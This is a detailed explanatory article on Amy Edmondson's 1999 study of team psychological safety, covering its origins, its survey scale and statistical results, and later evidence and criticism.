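# Amy Edmondson's 1999 Study of Team Psychological Safety

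## What is team psychological safety, and where did the idea come from?

Team psychological safety is a shared belief among members of a work team that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking. An interpersonal risk is the chance that something a person says or does in front of others will make them look incompetent or lead to embarrassment, rejection or punishment. The concept comes from Amy Edmondson's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), an article in the journal *Administrative Science Quarterly*. Edmondson, a professor at Harvard Business School, proposed a theory of team learning centered on this belief. She also wrote a seven-item survey scale to measure the belief, and tested the theory on teams at an office-furniture manufacturer.

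Edmondson's article is regarded as a founding study, although the term "psychological safety" was more than thirty years old when it was published. Psych Safety's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, a summary on a website for practitioners, gives the usual reasons: Edmondson took an idea from the literature on organizational change, redefined it as a property of teams and supplied a measure, and almost every later study cites her definition. UNSW BusinessThink's *Amy Edmondson on psychological safety in an uncertain world* credits her with coining the term "team psychological safety". Earlier writers had already introduced the broader idea, so she is the founder only of the team-level concept.

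### The problem Edmondson set out to explain

A team benefits when someone on it admits an error, asks for help or questions a plan. But colleagues may think less of that person, and some of those colleagues may have a say in promotions, raises and project assignments. Edmondson drew here on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who wrote in 1955 about the effort people put into saving their own and other people's face. Staying silent is also easy, because someone who worries about seeming incompetent can play down, even to themselves, what the team loses by not hearing about the mistake.

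Edmondson uses the term "learning behavior" for what a team does to obtain and use information about its work, such as seeking feedback, asking for help, discussing errors and experimenting. Some theorists of the time treated learning as an outcome, achieved once an organization's routines change. She sided with those who treated it as a process, including Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who had defined organizational learning in 1978 as detecting and correcting error. Under her definition, a team can do all of these things without improving. She acknowledged that learning behavior takes time with no assurance of results, and that it might even reduce efficiency for a team with highly routine work.

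Edmondson wanted to explain why some teams engage in more learning behavior than others by combining two existing approaches in one model. Researchers on team effectiveness, following Richard Hackman, mostly looked at structure, such as a well-designed task, the right members, and adequate resources. Some of them argued against paying attention to interpersonal factors at all. Researchers on organizational learning looked instead at people's unspoken beliefs about how others will react, but they relied mainly on rich case descriptions, which did not let them test explicit hypotheses.

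Edmondson took two conditions from the structural side, context support and team leader coaching. Context support is the information, resources, training and rewards that the organization gives a team. Team leader coaching is how far the leader is available, consults with members and reviews progress with them. She expected each to make a team feel safer. People with access to information and resources have less reason to be insecure or defensive. Team members also watch the leader more closely than they watch one another, so when a leader takes a challenge calmly, everyone present learns that making one is less risky. In her model, support and coaching raise psychological safety, safety makes learning behavior more likely, and learning behavior improves performance. Safety therefore contributes to results such as customer satisfaction only indirectly.

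Alongside psychological safety, Edmondson considered team efficacy, a team's shared belief that it can do its job. She reasoned that someone deciding whether to admit a mistake would want to know both that the team will not reject them and that it can do something useful with the information. A team might have one belief without the other, for example if its members are sure of their competence but afraid to admit mistakes.

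### What the definition includes and leaves out

Edmondson's short definition of team psychological safety is "a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking".

Team psychological safety is a belief about how teammates will respond when someone takes a social risk. The belief is mostly tacit, meaning people take it for granted, but discussing it openly does not change what it is. It must also be shared, so if half of a team feels safe and half does not, the team as a whole has no level of psychological safety. Because the risk is social, a crew doing physically dangerous work can still feel safe in Edmondson's sense, and so can a product team betting on a design that may fail.

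Edmondson distinguished psychological safety from several related concepts, of which group cohesiveness is the easiest to confuse with it. Research had shown that cohesiveness can make people less willing to disagree, as in groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for a close group's tendency to dismiss its own doubts. Members of such a group may like one another a great deal but take few interpersonal risks, even though the team looks safe from outside.

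Edmondson used "psychological safety" to mean confidence that the team will not embarrass, reject or punish someone for speaking up. She did not mean permissiveness or constant good feeling, and the idea is compatible with high standards and some uncomfortable meetings. Edmondson and Kerrissey were still correcting this misreading a quarter of a century later. *What People Get Wrong About Psychological Safety* (2025) lists six misconceptions, including that psychological safety means being nice, getting one's way or having a secure job.

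Of the related concepts, trust is the hardest to distinguish from psychological safety. Edmondson used a standard definition of trust, the expectation that other people's future actions will favor one's interests, so that one is willing to be vulnerable to them. Psychological safety, she wrote, involves trust but goes beyond it, to a climate of trust and mutual respect in which people are comfortable being themselves. This distinction is not very sharp, and she conceded that her data could not establish it conclusively. The State of Michigan's *Questions about Psychological Safety Answered*, citing a 2004 publication by Edmondson, distinguishes the two more clearly by who holds the perception. Trust usually concerns two parties, whereas most members of a team tend to perceive its psychological safety in the same way. One teammate may trust another without being trusted in return, but both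 see what happens in a meeting to the person who brings bad news.

### Schein and Bennis, then Kahn

Edmondson traced the concept to 1960s research on organizational change. In a 1965 book on changing people and organizations through group methods, Edgar Schein and Warren Bennis wrote that people need psychological safety before they can feel secure enough to change. They focused on individuals who had to give up an old way of working and needed to be given safety first.

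In 1990 the psychologist William Kahn examined when people bring what he called their "preferred self" into a job and when they hold it back, using two qualitative studies, one of summer-camp counselors and one of members of an architecture firm. As Psych Safety's *Psychological Conditions of Personal Engagement and Disengagement at Work* describes the argument, people tacitly ask themselves three questions in each situation: how meaningful is it to bring myself into this, how safe is it, and how available am I to do it? Kahn named the corresponding conditions meaningfulness, safety and availability. He argued that people engage when these conditions are met, meaning that they express themselves physically, cognitively and emotionally in the role, and that they otherwise withdraw and defend themselves.

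The Campbell Institute's *Personal Engagement and Psychological Safety* quotes Kahn's wording for all three. Safety is a feeling that one can be oneself at work, and put that self to use, "without fear of negative consequences to self-image, status, or career". Meaningfulness is a sense of return on investing oneself in the work, and availability is a sense of having the physical, emotional and psychological resources to do so. The institute, which works on workplace safety, adds that psychological safety alone is not enough, because a worker exhausted by overtime may feel perfectly free to raise a hazard and still lack the energy to do it.

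In Kahn's account, safety depended heavily on rank. People in his studies withdrew faster from conflict with those above them than from conflict with peers. The architecture firm was organized around a "father" figure, with a "favored son" and a "bad son" among the other roles, and these people differed greatly in how freely they could speak. Kahn's work was descriptive, however, and his ratings illustrate the model rather than test it.

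Kahn could ask why one architect spoke and another kept quiet, but Edmondson moved from the individual to the team and asked why whole teams differ, including teams that share an employer, a pay system and a set of official values. That question makes sense only if teammates have similar perceptions of safety. Edmondson expected them to, because they live under the same structural influences and learn from the same events. If several people on a team have watched a colleague admit a mistake and get an interested response, most of them will conclude that a mistake does not lead to rejection. Argyris and Schön had already argued that interpersonal threat gets in the way of learning, but they had not considered that groups might differ in how much threat their members expect. Researchers can measure this variation and compare it with what the teams do.

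A firm that treats one member as a favored son and another as a bad son has no single climate, and averaging psychological safety across the team would hide the difference that Kahn noticed.

Popular histories tend to trace the idea directly from Kahn to Edmondson. The New York Times named Kahn as the first to write about it, which leaves out Schein and Bennis. Psych Safety gives a more careful account. It says the field treats Kahn's paper as the origin of psychological safety as a workplace concept, but that the paper is better described as the first sustained treatment of an older idea. It adds that Edmondson's group-level work took up Kahn's definition and refined it. Most accounts don't mention that Edmondson's 1999 article credits Schein and Bennis and doesn't include Kahn in its reference list. She may still have known his work, and her phrase about people being comfortable being themselves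 is close to his language, but the article itself doesn't support the claim that her idea came directly from Kahn.

### The hospital study

The more immediate source of the 1999 article was an unexpected result. In the early 1990s, Edmondson joined a group of Harvard researchers who were counting medication errors in hospitals. She studied whether a unit's error rate was related to the qualities of its team, and she expected better-led units with better working relationships to make fewer mistakes. She published the results in 1996.

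Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* describes the study, which covered eight units chosen at random from two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reviewing charts daily, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. They counted errors that had harmed a patient and errors that could have. Edmondson separately surveyed 289 nurses, physicians and pharmacists about their units, and 159 responded. Another researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, observed and interviewed people in each unit and ranked the eight units by how openly people discussed mistakes.

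Detected errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days across the eight units, and the units that rated their leadership and teamwork highly had more of them. The error rate correlated .74 with both the nurse manager's coaching and the quality of relationships in the unit, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly. Sicker patients did not account for the association, which grew slightly stronger when Edmondson controlled for the severity of illness.

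Edmondson's explanation was that the better-led units were more willing to report their errors. The best evidence is that errors known only from voluntary reports correlated .79 with coaching, while those that chart review had also picked up correlated only .31, which was not statistically significant. If good coaching had caused more errors, the charts should have shown it too. The independent ranking of openness also matched the error rates closely, though one unit was clearly out of place.

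The evidence still has gaps. A survey score for willingness to report errors, the most direct measure of the proposed cause, correlated .55 with the error rate, but with only eight units this was not statistically significant. Edmondson wrote that actual errors and detected errors were inextricably confounded in her data. She could argue that willingness to report varied with how open the unit's leaders seemed, but she could not show that the open units made fewer mistakes, and she treated that idea as speculation. Either way, the units that most need improvement may have the best-looking records.

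Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) reported that nurse managers in the punitive units tended to wear business suits, and that one nurse who had made an error recalled being made to feel "like a two-year-old". In the more open units, managers often wore scrubs and talked with staff about their own mistakes. Edmondson told the magazine that the difference arose within small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, rather than from organizational culture, and that it had much to do with particular doctors and nurse managers.

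Edmondson made the same point in 1999 by quoting two nurses from different teams in one hospital. One explained that mistakes are serious because the drugs are toxic, "so you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager". The other said: "You get put on trial! People get blamed for mistakes". Both knew that an error could hurt a patient, which the first nurse saw as the obvious reason to speak up, while the second treated speaking up as a last resort.

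According to Psych Safety, Edmondson's 1996 paper never uses the term "psychological safety". She wrote instead about how safe people thought it was to discuss mistakes in their unit. In her survey, she asked whether a mistake in the unit "is held against you", and nearly the same sentence became the first item of the 1999 scale.

Some later texts wrongly state that the 1999 study took place in a hospital or among clinical teams, perhaps because it carried over so much from Edmondson's earlier hospital research. Imprecise dating may also contribute to the confusion. In *Creating Psychological Safety in the Workplace*, Nickisch introduces an interview with Edmondson by placing the hospital research in the late 1990s, several years after it began and close to the date of the later article. The 1999 article mentions the nurses only as background from the earlier work. The 51 teams whose answers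 Edmondson analyzed there all worked for the furniture company, in jobs that ranged from building chairs to selling them.

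## How did Edmondson test it, and what did she find?

Edmondson calls the furniture company "Office Design Incorporated", a pseudonym. It had about 5,000 employees and a reputation for innovation in its products and management. The company had been organizing people into teams since 1979, and it agreed to take part to get feedback on how well the teams were working.

Nobody at the company had a full list of its teams, so a manager in its organization development group wrote to managers across the firm to ask which teams were in their areas. They named 53. Edmondson describes 34 as functional teams, each made up of a manager or supervisor and the people who reported to them, in areas such as sales, manufacturing and accounting. Nine were self-managed teams of peers. Five product development teams and three project teams brought together people from several departments for a limited time. These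 figures add up to 51, the number of teams that later returned surveys, although Edmondson presents them as a breakdown of all 53. The newest team was four months old and the oldest about seven years.

### Interviews, surveys, and more interviews

Edmondson started with two four-day visits to the company, in which she observed eight team meetings and conducted 17 interviews, covering eight teams. She wanted to find out whether she could observe psychological safety and learning behavior there, and to hear how employees talked about them so that she could write survey questions in language they would recognize.

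Edmondson saw a clear contrast between two product development teams. Members of one had talked to more than a hundred customers and adjusted the project's goal as a result. They tried out many designs quickly, and one of them said of the others, "They're not out to corrupt my success." The other team hired a vendor to interview its customers and spent long stretches working out the details of a single solution, then abandoned it. Some of its members were reluctant to question the assignment because they worried about "getting their hands slapped." From remarks like these, Edmondson identified four beliefs that seemed to go with a safe team. Members believe that their teammates respect one another's abilities, take an interest in one another as people, mean well, and do not reject anyone for being themselves or saying what they think.

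She then surveyed all 496 members of the 53 teams, and 427 people from 51 teams replied, or 86 percent. The other two teams said they were too busy. Edmondson also sent a shorter survey about each team's learning behavior and performance to two or three managers outside the team who received or used its work. Of these 150 observers, 135 replied. Another researcher, who had not seen the survey results, interviewed 31 more managers about how the teams were set up and scored their descriptions. This gave Edmondson an outside check on what members said about their own circumstances. The interviewer's scores for context support correlated .33 with the members' answers.

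In the last phase, she set out to revisit the six teams with the highest survey scores for learning behavior and the six with the lowest. Seven of the twelve were available, four high-scoring and three low-scoring, and none had taken part in the first phase. She watched six of these teams at work and interviewed one or two members of each, and she interviewed every member of the seventh.

Edmondson and McManus (2007) later used the study as an example of when to combine interviews with statistics. Research on team effectiveness and organizational learning was developed enough to suggest formal hypotheses, but team psychological safety was a new concept with no established measure. The early interviews helped Edmondson write a measure, and the later ones helped her understand what was happening in the teams that could explain the statistical results.

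### What the survey asked

Team members rated seven statements about psychological safety on a 7-point scale, from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate". In substance, the statements were:

1. A mistake on this team tends to count against the person who made it. (Reverse scored)
2. Members can raise problems and difficult issues.
3. People here sometimes reject others because they are different. (Reverse scored)
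4. Taking a risk on this team is safe.
5. Asking teammates for help is difficult. (Reverse scored)
6. Nobody on the team would deliberately undermine my efforts.
7. My teammates value my particular skills and talents and make use of them.

Someone who agrees with items 1, 3 or 5 is describing an unsafe team, so researchers reverse the scores for these items, turning a 7 into a 1, a 6 into a 2, and so on. A high total then always means high safety. Edmondson mixed positive and negative statements to limit the effect of people answering every question the same way.

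The 1999 article identifies only the first item as reverse scored. *Relationships between changing communication networks and changing perceptions of psychological safety* (Luo, Jeon and colleagues, 2022), which used the same scale with scientists at a week-long training institute, lists all three negatively worded items as reverse scored. The correlations in Edmondson's appendix fit this too, because they are all positive, and it would be odd for "people reject others" to correlate positively with "members can raise problems" unless she had reversed one of them.

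Edmondson measured learning behavior with a separate seven-item scale. Its items covered, for example, whether the team regularly takes time to improve how it works, looks for information from customers and other departments, and invites outsiders to its discussions. The two scales could have measured the same thing, since a team that discusses problems openly might score well on both. To check, Edmondson used a factor analysis, which groups items by how strongly people's answers to them correlate. The fourteen items separated into exactly the two scales she had planned.

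### Whether the items and the teammates agree

It makes sense to combine seven items into one score only if they measure more or less the same thing. The usual check is Cronbach's alpha, which normally falls between 0 and 1 and is higher when a scale has more items or when the items correlate more strongly. The University of Virginia Library's *Using and Interpreting Cronbach's Alpha* gives a general formula based on the items' average variance and covariance. If the items are standardized to have the same variance, the formula needs only the average correlation between them, as JMP's *Cronbach's α* (2021), a help page for statistical software, explains:

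alpha = (k × r) / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of items and r is the average correlation. Edmondson's appendix lists the correlations for all 21 pairs of the seven items. They range from .28 to .56 and average about .395. Alpha is therefore (7 × .395) / (1 + 6 × .395), or 2.765 / 3.37, which comes to .82, the figure she published. Alpha also rises with the number of items. Her team efficacy scale had an only slightly lower average correlation, .36, but it had just three items and its alpha was .63.

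A high alpha does not show that teammates agree with one another. Each person's seven answers could be consistent even if two teammates described their team in opposite ways. Psychological safety would then be a characteristic of individuals, and a team average would mean very little.

Edmondson found that people on the same team described its psychological safety in similar terms. She tested for this agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in individuals' answers that lies between teams. It would be about zero if teammates' answers were no more alike than those of people on different teams. For psychological safety it was .39, the highest of any scale in the study. She also calculated it for internal motivation and job involvement, which should vary from person to person, and got .03 and .04.

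A value of .39 is high for team research. *Data Aggregation in Team Research* (Nijstad, Homan and colleagues, 2025) puts typical values at around .20 to .25 and counts .25 as a large effect. According to the paper, agreement matters because a researcher who averages teammates' answers to measure something like team climate is assuming that the team has a climate, that its members experience it in much the same way, and that the remaining differences in their answers are mostly error.

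An intraclass correlation of .39 means that 61 percent of the variation is within teams. But a team's average is more reliable than any one member's answer, for the same reason that seven items are more reliable than one. The alpha formula also applies here, with teammates in place of items. About eight people per team replied, so the reliability of a team's average is roughly (8 × .39) / (1 + 7 × .39), or .84. Edmondson could therefore treat safety as a property of the team and base her main analysis on 51 team averages.

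### The eight hypotheses

In Edmondson's model, support and coaching promote psychological safety, safety promotes learning behavior, and learning behavior improves performance. She divided the model into eight hypotheses, which the table groups by subject.

| Subject | Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, learning and performance | H1: Teams with more learning behavior perform better | Supported |
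| | H2: Safer teams have more learning behavior | Supported |
| | H3: Learning behavior mediates between safety and performance | Supported |
| Support and coaching | H6: Teams with more context support and coaching are safer | Supported, though coaching fell just short of significance |
| | H7: Safety mediates between support and coaching and learning behavior | Supported |
| Team efficacy | H4: Teams with more efficacy have more learning behavior | Supported |
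| | H5: This is still true after controlling for safety | Mixed, and counted as unsupported |
| | H8: Efficacy mediates between support and coaching and learning behavior | Not supported |

She tested them mainly with regressions. In the results below, B is the difference in the outcome associated with a one-point difference in the predictor. Adjusted R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictors account for, corrected for the number of predictors.

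Psychological safety was a strong predictor of learning behavior. When team members rated their own learning, B was .76 and adjusted R² was .63, so differences in safety accounted for 63 percent of the variation between teams. When the outside observers rated it, B was .46 and adjusted R² was .35. The two values of B are not directly comparable, because members used a 7-point scale and observers a 5-point scale. Context support and coaching were weaker predictors, accounting on their own for 45 and 38 percent of the variation in members' ratings. When Edmondson entered safety, efficacy, support and coaching together, only safety was still significant, whichever measure of learning she used.

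Edmondson used observers' ratings to measure performance, since the people who receive a team's work are well placed to judge it. She used team members' ratings to measure learning behavior, so that the same people did not rate both. Learning behavior predicted performance (B = .80, adjusted R² = .26). Adding context support and coaching raised the adjusted R² only to .27.

### Testing for mediation

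Teams with more psychological safety also performed better. Edmondson's model predicted that safety improved performance by increasing learning behavior, and she tested this with a three-step procedure that the psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny had published in 1986.

The proposed mediator must predict the outcome, and learning did predict performance (B = .80). The original predictor must also predict the mediator, and safety did predict learning (B = .76). The last step is to put safety and learning into one regression. By itself, safety predicted performance with a B of .67. With learning included, safety's B fell to .25 and was no longer significant (p = .42), while learning had a B of .60 and was still significant. If safety had no remaining link to performance, a coefficient at least as far from zero as .25 would still turn up 42 percent of the time. Edmondson therefore found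 no clear sign that safer teams performed better than other teams with similar amounts of learning behavior.

She used the same procedure for the first half of the model. Context support clearly predicted safety (B = .56, p < .001). Coaching fell just short of the usual .05 cutoff for significance (B = .33, p = .06), but both predictors were clearly significant in a further analysis of the 427 individual responses. In a regression predicting learning from safety, support and coaching, only safety was significant, as she expected.

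Edmondson also used the individual responses to check whether the results simply reflected different kinds of work. Average safety and learning differed between the four types of team. But neither team type nor how long members had been on the team significantly predicted safety once she took support and coaching into account.

The results for efficacy were less consistent. Efficacy predicted learning behavior by itself, but when Edmondson controlled for safety, it no longer predicted members' ratings of learning (B = .11) and still predicted observers' ratings (B = .22). She calls this mixed support when she presents the results but later counts the hypothesis as unsupported, for a total of six supported hypotheses out of eight. Efficacy also failed the second condition of the mediation test. Coaching and efficacy were correlated (.50), but coaching did not predict efficacy once context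 support was in the same regression (B = .01).

Edmondson thought these two failures might strengthen her main argument. Someone deciding whether to admit a mistake worries about how others will react, and believing the team is good at its job does little to ease that worry.

### The Stain Team and the Publications Team

The Stain Team was a self-managed production team with high scores for learning behavior. The plant often pulled team members away to do other jobs, leaving two or three people to do the work of six.

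Margie, a long-time member, described how the team responded when workers at the next stage of production reported drips on a part. In the past, she said, "we'd just try to find something wrong that person did". Now the team thanked them and fixed the part. She said team members reacted differently because they now believed the other workers wanted the product to be good and were not trying to put anyone down. Joe, another member, said that people used to claim not to remember doing a faulty job, but now they would say it was theirs.

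The team also sought criticism. When members were unsure about a part, they asked other people in the area whether they saw a problem with it, without saying what worried them. That way, they got an honest second opinion.

The Publications Team, which had low scores for learning behavior, prepared brochures and other material for a group of the company's dealers. One member said that the leader, Amanda, "doesn't want to know if things aren't going well". Another said that people were put down for being different. The newest member, who had been there for two months, had already noticed underlying tensions but didn't know where they came from.

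Amanda tried to divide the work fairly by giving each person their own assignments. She said they could help one another but were not working together to get everything done. Members complained that they got no honest feedback, had no chance to learn new skills, and that people were leaving while no one dealt with the problems. Some planned to leave themselves, while others meant to stay and keep to themselves as much as possible.

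Two other publications teams at the company had the same general task and a similar setup, which makes them especially useful comparisons. The Publications Team scored 3.9 for psychological safety, while the other two scored 5.0 and 5.9. For learning behavior, it scored 3.9 and they scored 4.2 and 5.4. Its members also rated their context support much lower, at 3.3 against 4.5 and 5.4. But the support ratings based on independent interviews with outside managers were nearly the same for all three teams, at 3, 3.5 and 3.5 on a 5-point scale.

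Safety and learning behavior went together in all seven teams that Edmondson revisited. Coaching and support were less consistently related to learning. The leader of a Help Desk team reported trying to coach its members, who nevertheless described constant conflict, while a product development team with an easygoing, passive leader had energetic discussions and sought feedback. All three low-learning teams had adequate support, and two of the four high-learning teams did not. Edmondson concluded that high-learning teams can often work around a shortage of people or time by discussing the problem and changing how they work. In low-learning teams, members keep their concerns to themselves, so the problems go unaddressed and give them further reason to stay quiet. She thought these teams were likely to remain in this cycle unless someone intervened.

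## How well does the evidence hold up?

Across the 51 teams, members' average ratings of psychological safety and of learning behavior correlated at .80. Edmondson's theory predicts a strong link, but a correlation this high could also mean that her two scales measured the same thing, perhaps how happy people were with their team.

### Are safety and learning separate things?

Measurement error usually makes a correlation look weaker than it really is, so the underlying link could be even closer than .80. Edmondson did not correct for this, but her published figures make it possible to do so. The standard correction is:

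corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of safety × reliability of learning)

Correcting for measurement error raises the .80 correlation between teams' average safety and learning scores to about .95. The reliability of a team's average depends on how well teammates agree, which Edmondson tested with an F ratio comparing the variation between teams with the variation within them. That reliability is (F − 1) / F, so her F ratios of 6.98 for safety and 5.79 for learning give reliabilities of .86 and .83. Using the scales' alphas of .82 and .78 instead would give a perfect correlation, .80 / √(.82 × .78) = 1.00, but alpha is not quite the right figure for team averages.

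If the true correlation were .95, almost no safe teams would fail to learn and almost no unsafe teams would learn a lot. But the true figure could be well below .95, because the correction assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated, and the same people rated both on the same survey. Someone who was annoyed with the team that day might have marked it down on both, which would push the .80 up. The size of this effect can't be estimated from the members' survey.

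Edmondson's factor analysis separated the safety and learning scales, but this is limited evidence that they are distinct. She used varimax rotation, which keeps factors uncorrelated with one another, so the analysis can show that the items fall into two groups but not how closely the groups are related. Some of the items are also similar in content, such as being able to bring up problems (safety) and speaking up to test assumptions (learning).

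The outside observers provide better evidence. Their ratings of a team's learning correlated .60 with members' ratings of its safety, and a member's mood on the day of the survey can't explain that. However, members' ratings of learning also correlated .60 with the observers' ratings, so the safety scale predicted observers' views of learning as well as the learning scale did. The observers also may not have distinguished clearly between learning and performance. Their ratings of the two correlated .81, so Edmondson avoided testing the relationship between them. Overall, there is good evidence that teams whose members feel safe look different to outsiders, but much weaker evidence that safety and learning are distinct.

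### Does safety cause learning?

Edmondson surveyed the teams only once and acknowledged that she therefore could not show causation. She also expected safety and learning to influence each other. If someone admits a mistake and nobody punishes them, the team feels safer, and the next admission is easier. A team's history might therefore matter as much as its initial design, but she could not test this with a single survey. Something else could also produce both safety and learning, such as a new leader who treats people well and holds regular reviews.

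Edmondson's conclusions about what makes a team psychologically safe are even less certain, because the ratings of coaching, context support and safety all came from the same survey of team members. She called these findings tentative.

Few later studies provide much stronger evidence about causation. In *Psychological safety*, a 2024 review for the British human resources body CIPD, Capezio, Barends and colleagues graded 89 workplace studies on how well they could support claims about cause and effect. Most were surveys taken at a single time, and only eight reached the top three of the five grades. The researchers also warn that some supposed results of safety, such as team cohesion, may be causes of it.

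The review does include a few controlled experiments. In one, leaders gave teams mastery goals, which encourage people to focus on learning a task instead of on how others will judge them. This raised psychological safety by .78 of a standard deviation, a large effect, which is good evidence that leaders can make a team feel safer. The effects of the added safety are harder to measure, because researchers can't assign a team to feel safe. They have to change something else, such as the team's goals, which might affect learning in other ways.

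In *Paradise Lost (and Restored?)*, Bransby, Kerrissey and Edmondson (2025) used data collected over time from more than 10,000 healthcare workers. They found that people in their first year on a team felt safer than their longer-serving colleagues, but lost this advantage as they stayed. This complicates Edmondson's 1999 argument that teammates come to share a belief about safety because they go through the same events, since newcomers have not yet gone through them.

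### How firm is the performance result?

In the 1999 data, learning behavior was the best single predictor of observers' ratings of performance, but the differences were small. It explained 26 percent of the variation, compared with 23 percent for coaching, 22 for context support, 21 for psychological safety and 17 for efficacy. The correlation between learning behavior and performance across the 51 teams was .52, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about .29 to .70. Another sample of the same size could easily rank the predictors differently.

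Coaching and context support together also explained 26 percent. When Edmondson put both into a regression with learning behavior, the coefficient for learning fell from .80 to .40 and was no longer significant. All of these figures are consistent with the view that team performance depends mainly on structure.

The evidence for mediation is also weak. When learning was added to the regression, safety's coefficient fell from .67 to a nonsignificant .25, but failing to detect a direct effect does not show that there is none. The 95 percent confidence interval around .25 runs from about −.4 to .9. That range includes both zero, which would mean safety works entirely through learning, and the original .67, which would mean none of its effect does. The interval is wide because safety and learning nearly always went together. To separate their effects, Edmondson would have needed more teams that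 were high on one and low on the other.

The mediation test also relies on an assumed order of causes. If good coaching made team members feel safer, led them to review their work and improved their results, the test could indicate that safety improved performance through learning even if neither safety nor learning had any effect on performance.

Edmondson did not expect learning to improve performance everywhere. She wrote that teams on a machine-paced assembly line have little opportunity to use new information, and that feedback is built into their task. She also advised caution in applying results from one company to others, and noted that 51 teams were too few to examine all the variables that came with four types of team. Her survey items overlapped with related ideas, especially trust, so she wanted more research before drawing firm conclusions about psychological safety.

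### What later studies found

In *Psychological Safety* (2017), Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues combined 136 independent samples covering more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. They analyzed studies of individuals separately from studies of groups, averaged the correlations and corrected them for measurement error.

| Outcome | Correlation with safety, individuals | Correlation with safety, groups |
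|---|---|---|
| Learning behavior | .62 (15 samples) | .52 (21 samples) |
| Information sharing | .52 (19 samples) | .50 (9 samples) |
| Task performance | .43 (18 samples) | .29 (33 samples) |
| Creativity | .13 (10 samples) | .29 (8 samples) |

Safety is more closely related to learning than to performance at both levels, as one would expect if safety improves performance only indirectly. But its correlation with performance is modest, at .29, which means that differences in safety account for about 8 percent of the variation in groups' performance.

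Edmondson's correlations were much higher than the later averages. Before correction, the average group-level correlation with psychological safety was .42 for learning and .24 for task performance. Hers were .80 for members' ratings of learning, .60 for observers' ratings of learning and .47 for observers' ratings of performance. Her study was right about the direction of the effects but probably overstated their size.

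Even the later averages may be too high. Only 13 percent of the correlations Frazier and colleagues used came from studies in which different people rated safety and the other variable. Correlations were 27 percent higher when the same people rated both at the same time than when different people rated them at different times. Among individuals, safety correlated .40 with subjective ratings of task performance but only .07 with objective measures, such as performance in a course. The correlation with task performance was also .54 in published studies and .19 in unpublished ones, which suggests that studies with weak results were less likely to be published. Neither of the last two differences was significant among groups.

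Some of their other checks were more favorable. Safety still predicted individuals' task performance after they controlled for related factors one at a time, including trust in the leader, autonomy and engagement with the job. Of the 12 relationships they could check for the effect of timing, only the one with job satisfaction was significantly weaker when safety and the other variable were measured at different times.

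Most managers heard about psychological safety from Google rather than from academic research. Google's Project Aristotle looked for what made some of the company's teams more effective than others. Julia Rozovsky of Google reported in 2015 that psychological safety was "far and away the most important" of the team dynamics the project had identified, and a New York Times article made the project much more widely known the following year. The project shows that Edmondson's idea seemed useful to a large employer, but Google has not published the data, so outsiders can't check the result. Because the project compared existing teams, it also has the same difficulty showing causation as Edmondson's survey. Edmondson and Kerrissey have both disclosed paid consulting work for Google.

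### When safety fails to help

Sanner and Bunderson (2015) combined 51 studies in *When feeling safe isn't enough*. They found that safety was more strongly associated with learning and performance when the work was knowledge-intensive, meaning it was complex, called for creativity and required people to make sense of unclear situations. This fits Edmondson's remark about the assembly line, which few researchers had pursued. Of 20 papers with a hypothesis about safety and team learning, 17 did not suggest that the relationship depended on anything else.

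Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli (2023), in *The limits of psychological safety*, argued that too much safety can harm performance. From five studies of how well people carried out their routine duties, they concluded that performance was better at moderate levels of safety but declined at high levels, unless people also felt collectively accountable for results. Their explanation was that safety can distract people from routine tasks. In Knowledge at Wharton's *The downside of psychological safety in the workplace*, Cappelli said that nobody wants a nurse to try something different when giving medicine.

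The website Psych Safety, which promotes the concept, has published a detailed critique of the paper by Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli. For three of their studies, they give the point at which more safety starts to go with worse performance, and it is at the 97th percentile or above, where there are very few data. They also test for a curve by adding the square of safety to the regressions. If performance rises and then falls, the coefficient of the squared term should be negative, but it was positive for six of the seven outcomes. The strongest of the five studies used secret shoppers' scores and revenue per hour at a retail chain. Where accountability was low, stores with more safety had worse service and lower productivity. According to the critique, a decline at high levels of safety is possible, but the paper does not establish one.

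The nurse example also fits poorly with what Edmondson meant by safety, because a nurse can follow the protocol strictly and still feel safe admitting that she once failed to.

A 2022 study of New York City schools, *When is psychological safety helpful in organizations?*, is harder to dismiss. Higgins, Dobrow and colleagues analyzed more than 170,000 survey responses from teachers in 545 schools over three years. They also measured felt accountability, or how far people feel answerable for their work. To their surprise, schools did best over time when accountability was relatively high and psychological safety was relatively low. They suggest that without accountability, people may use a safe climate mainly to complain.

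Edmondson and Kerrissey argue that safety and high standards are independent and that a group facing uncertainty needs both. That could explain why safety alone did not help the schools, but if they were right, the schools with high levels of both should have done best, and they did not.

There are several reasons not to take the schools study as a refutation of Edmondson's theory. According to Psych Safety's summary, "low" safety in the study meant a score of 2.6 on a four-point scale, so these were not fearful schools. The study measured performance by whether a school met a federal target based on test scores, which is only loosely related to Edmondson's theory. Teachers also do most of their work alone in a classroom, and the survey asked about the whole school instead of a team. Still, the findings count against the idea that raising safety will always improve an organization's performance.

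Psychological safety can also make it easier for a team to behave unethically. Frazier and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Pearsall and Ellis, who found that teams with a strongly utilitarian outlook, which judged actions by their results, were more likely to cheat when psychological safety was high. Suggesting that the team cheat is an interpersonal risk because teammates may be shocked, and the risk is smaller on a team that doesn't reject people for what they say. Edmondson and Kerrissey respond to such concerns that leaders should punish unethical behavior and can do so without making people afraid to speak, but this helps only if the leader finds out about the cheating and disapproves of it.

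### The scale since 1999

Edmondson's seven items are still the most common way to measure psychological safety, but researchers have done little to check them. Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety*, reviewed 217 studies published up to October 2021, with data from about 504,000 people. Average internal consistency was acceptable, with alphas of .77 to .81. But they found very little evidence on other basic questions, such as whether people give similar answers when they retake the survey. This matters because safety may change quickly. In one study that Frazier and colleagues cite, people's ratings six weeks apart correlated only .27.

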